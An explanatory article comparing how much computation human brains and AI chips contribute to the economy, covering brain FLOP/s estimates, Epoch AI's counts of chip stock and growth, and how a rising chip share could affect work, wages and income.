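# How much of the economy's computation is done by human brains and how much by AI chips, and what a shift would do to growth

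## What is being compared

Producing almost anything requires processing information, such as reading an order, planning a route or deciding whether a weld will hold. Human brains still do nearly all of this, but a small part now runs on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The combined capacity of these chips rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The number of working brains barely changes each year. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask what share of the economy's computation chips perform, and how a rising share would affect growth, wages and profits.

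The share of work done by AI chips depends on how the work is measured. Suppose an accounts office handles 6,000 supplier invoices a week. Ten clerks, each working 40 hours, enter 4,000 of them in the ledger, and an AI model on rented chips enters the other 2,000 equally well. Measured by invoices, the chips do a third of the work. Counting arithmetic operations gives a different share, and so does comparing the office's payroll with its bill for chips.

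### The vocabulary

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations, so a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. People in the field use "compute" for both the speed and the count. The AI chips here are Nvidia's GPUs (which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium series and a few others that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes. The ordinary processors in laptops and office servers don't count as AI chips.

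Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The rate depends on how many binary digits each number has. Epoch AI uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs just under 2 × 10^15 operations a second. In 16-bit arithmetic a chip performs roughly half as many, and the usual round figure for an H100 is 10^15 operations a second. Choosing 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic hardly affects comparisons between chips, since most of them slow down by about the same factor, but it changes any comparison with a brain by a factor of two.

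AI companies use chips for training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers against huge amounts of text and other data until its outputs improve. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time the office sends an invoice.

Capacity also differs from use. Epoch AI's totals add up the peak speeds of chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some not yet switched on, and real performance can fall short of the specification. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) guessed that computers of every kind would do 20 times as much useful computation if someone could keep them all busy, which puts average use at about 5 per cent. Much of that unused capacity is presumably in home computers like his own, and AI chips, which cost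 tens of thousands of dollars each, are idle far less.

But a busy AI chip may still be waiting for data. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) modelled inference with limits on memory, the network between chips and delay as well as arithmetic, and found that faster answers cost more. Two chips with the same FLOP/s can therefore differ in how much they produce. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

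Economists often treat production as a set of tasks that people, machines or both can carry out. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) writes the quantity of any one kind of work as *X = L + Q/α*, where *L* is the hours of work people do, *Q* is the computation chips contribute, and α is the computation needed to do what a person does in one hour. If an hour of invoice entry takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is half an hour on an H100 at full speed, then a hundred H100-hours add the same amount of work as 200 hours of a clerk's time.

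The plus sign means that people and chips are substitutes within a task, so more of one makes up for less of the other. Across tasks, they are often complements. Faster invoice entry gives the accountant who approves payments more to approve, and her time becomes more valuable because the office cannot pay a bill until someone approves it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output no matter how much there is of the other.

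### What counts as economically relevant

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. Whether such a forecast comes true depends on what one counts. "Economically relevant computation" has at least three readings. *Raw operations* includes everything that brains and chips compute, for any purpose. *Paid operations* includes only what they compute to produce something that someone pays for. *Work done* counts completed tasks instead of operations, converting chip time into hours of human work at the exchange rate for each task. Under each reading, the chip share is the fraction of the combined human and chip total that comes from chips.

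A raw count of brain operations includes sleep, because the brain stays active all night. A full-time worker spends about 40 of the week's 168 hours at work, so her raw count is about four times her paid count. Across the population the gap is wider, because the raw count also includes children and pensioners. No statistical office treats sleep as work. One could argue that it belongs to production because it keeps the working brain in order, but the same argument would include eating, which isn't treated as work either.

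A driver's visual cortex, the part of the brain that turns light into a picture of the road, does much the same job whether she is driving a taxi or taking her own car to the beach. Paid operations include the taxi and leave out the beach. They also raise a question with no good answer: does the whole brain count during a shift, or only the parts that the driving needs? For work done this makes no difference. What matters is the trip, and the exchange rate is whatever computation a self-driving system needs to make the same trip, even if that is a thousandth of what the cortex performs. (A self-driving taxi needs energy too. For physical jobs Restrepo suggests reading *Q* as a bundle of energy and computation.)

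Counting operations can greatly understate how much work a machine has taken over. A clerk might take an hour to add up a thousand figures, and if her brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in that time. A spreadsheet needs only about a thousand operations to replace that full hour of work. Spreadsheets run on ordinary processors, so they don't count towards the AI chips' share, but an AI model that replaces clerks raises the same problem.

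The value of an hour's work also changes once a machine can do it, so anyone who measures work done has to say which year's prices apply. When adding is nearly free, nobody pays a clerk to do it. *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, points out that more than half of England's people once worked in agriculture and far fewer do now, yet farm machines plainly do not account for half of today's economic value. The post proposes weighting tasks by their value after the economy has adjusted. By that rule, the hour of a clerk's adding that a spreadsheet replaces is worth almost nothing, while at the old wages it is still worth an hour's pay.

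Rendering a video game on a graphics chip adds as much to raw operations as using the chip to process invoices. It is less clear whether the rendering adds to paid operations. A company that streams games for a subscription sells the rendering, but a player who owns the chip has bought equipment for their own enjoyment. Converting a chip's output into human hours makes sense only for work that someone would pay a person to do. At one hour per hand-drawn frame, a console showing 60 frames a second would equal 216,000 artists, but nobody would hire that many to draw a game as it is played. Chip counts mostly avoid the problem by leaving out gaming hardware. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) excludes AMD's gaming GPUs, which people can use for AI but which AMD did not design for it.

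A training run is harder to classify. It performs an enormous number of operations now for work that the model will do later, and nobody buys the run itself. A count of raw operations includes the whole run when it happens. Under the other two readings, training resembles building a factory, because people are paid to do it but its product comes later, through inference. It can also be funded like a factory, from current profits. The chip analyst Dylan Patel described Anthropic as able to turn $10 of inference capacity into $50 of revenue and put the profit into training.

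Counting a model's training run as well as the invoices it later enters would count some of the same product twice. A comparison that leaves out training for chips should also leave out schooling for people. Altman drew this parallel when asked about electricity, saying that a human takes 20 years to train and arguing that humans and AI should be compared once both are trained (Fortune, 2026).

### Why the most useful reading is the hardest to measure

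For economics, the most important measure is the amount of work done. An office pays to have invoices entered, however many operations that takes. If a new model halves the computation per invoice, the same chips can enter twice as many invoices with the same number of operations, and the effect on its clerks' jobs depends on the number of invoices entered.

But this reading needs an exchange rate for every task, and few exist. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, used the prices that AI companies charge to work one out for tasks that models could already complete, mostly in software. An hour of expert labour came to about half an hour on an H100. The invoice example uses that figure, which could be far off for invoices. Even the output of a known set of chips depends on what they run and how they are set up. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* requires specifying the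 model (Kimi K2.6, an open one), the chips (3.4 million of two recent Nvidia types), their arrangement (72 to a rack) and the kind of request.

For some work, people would disagree about whether an exchange rate exists. Restrepo supposes that, with enough computation, a machine could make up for lacking a therapist's human touch, so the exchange rate is very high but finite. Someone who thinks patients want a person in the room would call it infinite, which would mean that no number of chips could do the work.

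Counting raw operations requires much less information. For chips, an analyst multiplies the number of chips by the speed on the specification sheet, without needing to know what any of them is doing. For brains, the analyst multiplies the number of people by an estimate of a brain's operations per second. That estimate is very uncertain, but the analyst needs only one rather than thousands.

Altman has also used an intermediate measure, tokens, which are the word fragments that language models read and write. *Output per frontier AI model*, a compilation on a commentator's website, quotes his December 2025 estimate that one AI company produces something like 10 trillion tokens a day, and his prediction that a company's models will produce more tokens than all of humanity. Tokens are at least output, and companies can count them exactly, but they are a poor unit of work because approving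 an invoice takes one word and an idle chat can take thousands.

### Computation, work and income

The accounts office example distinguishes the chips' shares of computation, work and income, which people often confuse. Suppose a clerk costs 30 dollars an hour and an H100 costs 12 dollars an hour, roughly the cloud price used in Milkweed's estimate. The 2,000 invoices the chips process would have taken clerks 200 hours, so they take 100 H100-hours at Milkweed's exchange rate.

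| One week in the office | Clerks | Rented chips | Chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work (invoices) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| Computation, if a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 20% |
| Computation, if a brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.025% |
| Income (what the office pays) | $12,000 | $1,200 | 9% |

Both brain speeds lie within the range that Restrepo uses, so switching from one to the other can cut the chips' share of computation from a fifth to one part in 4,000, even though the chips still process the same invoices. The chips' share of income is below their share of work because they do for 6 dollars what costs 30 in wages. The two shares would be equal at 60 dollars per H100-hour. If chips became cheaper still, they could process more of the invoices while their share of income fell.

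Economists track a country's labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of buildings, land, machines, patents and chips, so the labour share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

US figures diverge in a similar way. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a Peterson Institute for International Economics paper summarised in the newsletter Import AI, measures the American AI sector by spending, capacity and output. Spending on compute rose about 2.4-fold, from 90 billion dollars in 2024 to 219 billion in 2025. Capacity more than tripled each year. Output, adjusted for the falling price of a given level of AI performance, grew nearly 24-fold in 2025, but revenue rose only moderately because prices fell almost as fast as output rose. The output figure is the least certain because it relies on assumptions about training costs and on the price of reaching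 a fixed benchmark score, which is quite different from completing a job.

### The argument from a small share

One argument is that the chip share limits AI's effects on output and wages. Those effects have to be small for now, because chips could do only a small part of the world's work even if AI models were good at everything. Milkweed estimates that the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, or about 1 per cent of roughly a billion knowledge workers. On this argument, the share will rise because the stock of chips is multiplying and each task needs less computation over time, while the number of people hardly changes. Assuming that the cost of inference keeps falling at least tenfold a year, Milkweed projects that chips could do about 1 per cent of knowledge work in 2025, 10 per cent in 2026 and all of it in 2027. Restrepo's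 model implies that in the long run, once chips do most of the work, output should grow about as fast as computing capacity, pay should follow the cost of the computation that could replace each worker, and most income should go to the chips' owners.

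## How much computation human brains do at work

Researchers have to infer the brain's speed from biology, from programs that do part of a brain's job, or from physics, because it has no specification sheet as a chip does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to produce an estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to forecast when AI systems might match people. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100, is enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

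Carlsmith's numbers are rough. His background is in philosophy, he found no consensus among neuroscientists, and he suspects that the experts he interviewed lean towards low figures. He used four methods to estimate the numbers, and he trusts the first most.

### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. At each synapse, the junction between two neurons, an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. If the voltage rises enough, that cell fires a spike of its own. The first method counts how often spikes arrive at synapses and estimates how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one.

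Each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in all. Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second. Older estimates often assumed about 100, but Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, which found that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, its effect might take a single operation to compute, adding the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case details such as the timing of the voltage change matter (one published estimate includes 40 for the timing alone).

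| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Whole brain, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

The low and high columns are Carlsmith's. The middle column uses values from within his ranges. If 300 trillion synapses each receive one spike every three seconds, they handle 10^14 spikes a second, and at ten operations per spike that makes 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, in which case an H100 is nearly twice as fast as a brain at the middle estimate.

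A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. The simplest rule needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, need about a million. For 100 billion neurons, that is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for it, partly because the standard way of training artificial neural networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little, since most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed.

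These estimates could be too low. The count assumes that a synapse needs no computation except when a spike arrives, but a simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before adding any other detail. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the method assumes. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron, and the network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's arithmetic, about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a whole brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence, because a smaller network might predict the output equally well. Predicting a neuron's output may also take more computation than the neuron can usefully do, just as predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer even though the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

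Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave higher figures because they asked how much computation it would take to copy a brain in software. They estimated that a coarse model of populations of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s and a model of individual spikes needs 10^18. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the AI research group AI Impacts, also lists their figures for a copy that includes the electrical behaviour inside each neuron (10^22) and for one that includes its chemistry (10^25). When Sandberg and Bostrom polled a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to think the right level of detail was between spikes and chemistry. The computation needed at that level is well above Carlsmith's range, but an accounts office doesn't need a copy of a clerk's brain to get its invoices entered.

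Simulating a machine's parts can take far more computation than doing the machine's work. Carlsmith's example is the V100, an older Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks roughly 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and budgeted one operation per transistor per tick would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses may overstate the brain's requirements in the same way, and on balance Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower figure stronger than the reasons to expect a higher one.

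### Scaling up from the eye

The second method avoids the question of detail by starting from nervous tissue whose job computers can already do, at least roughly. The usual choice is the retina, the layer of cells in the eye that first processes an image before the optic nerve carries the result to the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each of the nerve's million fibres carries information about edges and movement in one patch of the visual field. In his experience, a robot-vision program needed about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement, and ten updates a second seemed enough. A retina would then do 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations a second. The brain weighs roughly 100,000 times as much as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

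Carlsmith repeated the exercise with two neural networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, one built from salamander recordings and the other from primate recordings. Scaled to a full human retina, they would need about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by weight, energy use, or the number of neurons or synapses.

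The newer retina figures are at least 10,000 times as high as Moravec's, partly because the task is different. Moravec's program only had to find edges and movement, while the networks have to reproduce the retina's own spikes. For economic purposes, Moravec's version of the question is better because the work done is what counts.

Carlsmith gives all these estimates less weight than the synapse count. The retina has fewer connections and much less feedback than most of the brain, and it probably changes less with experience. Estimates from the visual cortex avoid some of these problems, but nobody is sure what all of the visual cortex does. Carlsmith takes these estimates as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't much too low. He also cites Eric Drexler, who looked at the computation used by programs for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded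 that 10^15 FLOP/s would match the brain's capacity.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In a 2016 paper, Sandberg divided the brain's power of about 20 watts by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit and got at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. At body temperature, the formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10^21. An ordinary addition of two 8-bit numbers discards about 8 bits, so the limit in FLOP/s is nearer 10^21.

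This limits how much computation a brain can do with its energy, but a computer that imitates the brain could in principle need to do more, because some physical processes use very little energy but take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the computer would need to exceed the limit, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

The remaining method is based on how many connections signals cross in the brain each second, which AI Impacts estimated at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14. The few computers it compared performed several hundred floating-point operations per crossing. If brains have the same ratio, they run at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether they do, and there is no obvious reason why they should, since engineers choose how to divide a computer's budget between arithmetic and moving data. Carlsmith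 mentions the method mainly to encourage further work on it.

### What a brain's FLOP/s figure means

Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does. Many people object that a FLOP/s figure for a brain is meaningless because neurons do not perform floating-point operations. Carlsmith partly agrees. He compares the brain to a steel bridge. Asking how many bricks the bridge is equivalent to makes little sense, but someone who wants to build a brick bridge over the same river can still ask how many bricks would be enough. The estimate doesn't depend on brains working like chips, and a better design might need far fewer operations.

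The computation of the world's brains is therefore best understood as the chip computation that would be enough to replace them. It is a crude version of Restrepo's exchange rate that uses one rate for everything people do. That rate has to be high enough for the most demanding thing a brain can do, so it will be too high for most tasks.

A second part of the objection is that having a brain's FLOP/s does not give a computer a brain's abilities. Carlsmith fully agrees. When he was writing, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times the central estimate for a brain, but nobody had a program that could make it do one clerk's whole job. Software is often the obstacle even for tiny nervous systems. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 no one had built a simulation that behaved like the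 real worm across a wide range of conditions, and computing power did not seem to be the main difficulty. Memory can be another obstacle. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

Brains also learn from much less data than AI models do. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself in training, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Evolution may have done much of a person's training in advance, but whatever people inherit must be compact, because the human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, far too little to specify the strengths of 10^14 synapses. This inheritance could still be very valuable, for instance if it includes a good learning rule.

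Carlsmith's figure for the brain covers learning as well as working, while the computation for running a finished AI model leaves out its training. Training can take far more computation than a single use. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions took about 10^19 operations to train and 10^10 to label a picture. When the tax rules change, a clerk learns the new ones from a few cases during working hours. A model can often follow a new rule if someone puts it in the instructions, but changing the model itself means more training.

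### Hotz's person of compute

In *A Person of Compute*, a 2023 blog post, the programmer George Hotz proposed a unit called a person, equal to 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is the speed of 64 A100s, the Nvidia chips that came before the H100. They fill one rack and draw about 30 kilowatts, and at the time they cost about 250,000 dollars. Hotz doesn't explain the number, but it equals an estimate that Ray Kurzweil published in 1999, which assumed 100 trillion connections each doing 200 calculations a second. Carlsmith thinks that firing rates of that order are much too high. Still, Hotz's figure is within Carlsmith's range and only 20 times his central estimate.

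Hotz used the unit to express training runs in human terms. The large version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, took about a million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 A100s. He reckoned that this equaled 32 people working for three weeks, or about 2 person-years. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, it would be nearly 40 person-years. Both figures assume that people work around the clock. If a working year has 2,000 hours, the training run equals 8 years of work even at Hotz's own conversion rate.

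### From one brain to the workforce

The same adjustment works for the whole world. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the brains of all 8 billion or so people perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Roughly 3.5 billion people have jobs. If they work 40 of the week's 168 hours on average, about 830 million (3.5 billion × 40/168) are working at a typical moment. Their brains perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP/s, a tenth of the total for all people.

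| Whose brains, and when | People | Hours a week | FLOP/s at 10^15 per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all the time | 8 billion | 168 | 8 × 10^24 |
| People with jobs, all the time | 3.5 billion | 168 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| People with jobs, while working | 3.5 billion | 40 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Knowledge workers, while working | 1 billion | 40 | 2.4 × 10^23 |

Refining the round figures for employment and hours would change the totals little. A 45-hour week would raise the third total to about 9 × 10^23. Adding unpaid care and housework would raise the totals more.

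The last row uses Milkweed's count of roughly a billion knowledge workers. This is the natural comparison for AI models that work only through a computer, which can process invoices but can't pick fruit. The count leaves out farm workers and drivers, who use their brains just as much. Seeing and moving take a great many neurons, and the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons.

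Averaging over the week makes sense because chips can run at night. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) did not make this adjustment in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* when they converted Carlsmith's figure into a cost per worker. They multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by all the seconds in a year to get about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so enough hardware to match one worker would cost 15,000 dollars. But someone who works 2,000 hours a year uses only 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP on the job. Hardware that runs day and night could supply that for about 3,600 dollars, assuming that work can be delayed until night and that software as efficient as a brain exists.

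All the totals in the table depend on how much computation a single brain does, which is very uncertain. The top of Carlsmith's range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the computation of people at work could be anywhere from 8 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The choice of which brains and hours to count matters much less, since counting only knowledge workers' brains at work instead of everyone's brains all the time divides the total by about 33.

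These totals all grow slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort, which is only one kind of human thinking, grows by less than 5 per cent a year. It also estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, because of better software as well as more chips.

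## How much computation AI chips do

The computation chips do is easier to estimate than the computation brains do, because manufacturers publish each chip's speed and report what they earn from selling it. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the total capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 12 million for mid-2025, 16 million for the end of September and 20 million for the end of December.

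The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, from 12 million to about 31 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, or about 26 per cent a quarter, they sold 5 million and then 6.3 million in the next two quarters, which also brings the stock to 31 million. (Both growth rates come from the same database, so this only checks that its figures are consistent.) The peak speed of 31 million H100-equivalents is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 6 × 10^22 in 8-bit.

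Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for one type of chip in one quarter mostly run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. A range that wide for the whole stock would be 21 to 47 million. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors for different chips should partly cancel.

The estimate is most reliable for Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60 per cent of the total. Epoch AI starts with the revenue in Nvidia's accounts, then uses press and analyst reports to estimate each chip type's price and share of that revenue. It checks the results against some shipment totals that Nvidia has disclosed. For the last quarter of 2023, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s and H200s (with a range of 356,000 to 501,000) at 25,000 dollars each. The estimate also includes about 15,000 older A100s, which add only 4,800 H100-equivalents because each is about a third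 as fast as an H100.

Epoch AI bases its figures for Google's TPUs on the accounts of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, although the size of Amazon's data centres sets a minimum. It describes its ranges for Huawei's chips as "relatively unprincipled". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, but its growth rate and Nvidia share match Epoch AI's, so the total probably isn't a separate estimate.

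### How fast the stock is growing

When it released the database, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

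Much of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the years covered. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the 3.3 figure is a trend fitted to quarterly sales. It includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence for this is not statistically significant. By July, Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had not yet booked any revenue from it, so the apparent slowdown could be a lull between generations.

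The stock and new sales can also grow at different rates over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while the amount of new capacity grew 2.7-fold. Working backwards from 20 million gives these approximate figures, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Year | Added during the year | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 1.7 | |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9-fold |
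| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3-fold |

How much the stock grows in a year depends on how large that year's sales are compared with everything sold before. After the surge of 2023 there was still little older stock, so sales in 2024 almost quadrupled the total. As the stock builds up, its growth rate falls towards that of sales, and by mid-2026 the two were nearly equal, at 2.6 and 2.5 times a year. If sales stayed at 6.3 million a quarter, the stock would still grow by about 80 per cent in the first year and 45 per cent in the second.

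Epoch AI never subtracts chips that owners have scrapped, but this matters little because chips sold before 2024 make up only 5 or 6 per cent of the mid-2026 stock in the table. The table's estimate for the end of 2024 is higher than the 4 million that Milkweed used to work out how many people chips could replace.

Computing capacity grew more slowly before the AI boom. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers grew 58 per cent a year from 1986 to 2007, doubling about every 18 months. The combined computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. In 2007, the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second. If an instruction counts as one operation, about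 6,400 H100s could do as much. Hilbert and López compared their total with the nerve impulses in a single brain, which they put at 10^17 a second at most.

### Why the count leaves out CPUs and phones

Hilbert and López counted personal computers, phones and games consoles. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, because it wants to understand the progress and effects of AI. The other devices have substantial theoretical capacity. If 4 billion phones could each perform 10^13 8-bit operations a second, together they would perform 4 × 10^22 a second, two-thirds as much as all the AI chips.

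In practice, phones can contribute much less than that, because they spend most of the day idle and running hard drains their batteries. Large AI models don't fit in a phone's memory, and splitting one across thousands of phones would be far too slow, since the pieces have to exchange results for every word. There is a stronger case for counting home computers with good graphics chips. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on such a chip are a year or less behind the best models anywhere. If people start using them for a lot of paid work, a count that leaves out home computers will understate the chip share.

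CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer and server, do part of the work of AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* explains that agents work by calling tools, ordinary programs that read a file, query a database or run a test. When the accounts office's model checks an invoice against the ledger, the model runs on an AI chip and the database search runs on a CPU. Measuring only the AI chip's time therefore understates the computation per invoice, though a database search usually takes far fewer operations than running a large model.

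### From chips sold to chips at work

A newly sold chip can't be used until it is installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay between sale and use can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may book a sale before the chip reaches a data centre, for instance when it sells to a server maker. If the delay is one quarter, 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, 12 million were.

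Chips that are running can still be idle, but probably not for long. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, which gives owners a good reason to keep theirs busy. (Whether there are enough chips to meet demand is a separate question.)

Even a busy chip rarely gets near its peak speed. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 H100s and reported that the chips ran at about 40 per cent of their peak. Inference can use a far smaller share of a chip's peak speed, depending on how many requests the chip handles at once. The number of operations that chips actually perform should therefore be well below the peak total, perhaps less than half of it.

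Estimates of work done don't need this correction if they measure computation in rented chip-hours. Milkweed's exchange rate, for instance, comes from the prices AI companies charge, which have to cover the time chips spend waiting. Reducing the number of chips to allow for waiting and then applying that rate would count the same loss twice.

### Who uses the chips

AI chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Google owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. But many owners rent their chips to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use.

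Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading AI developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
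| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence behind it. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into a number of chips. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type draws, about 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of the server and 1.8 for a newer GB200, plus some overhead. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives a very similar result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's figure is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors.

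The five developers' central estimates add up to 6.1 million. That is 38 per cent of the world's running capacity if installation takes one quarter, and about half if it takes two. Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably under half. The share is likely to rise, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the rest of the industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023.

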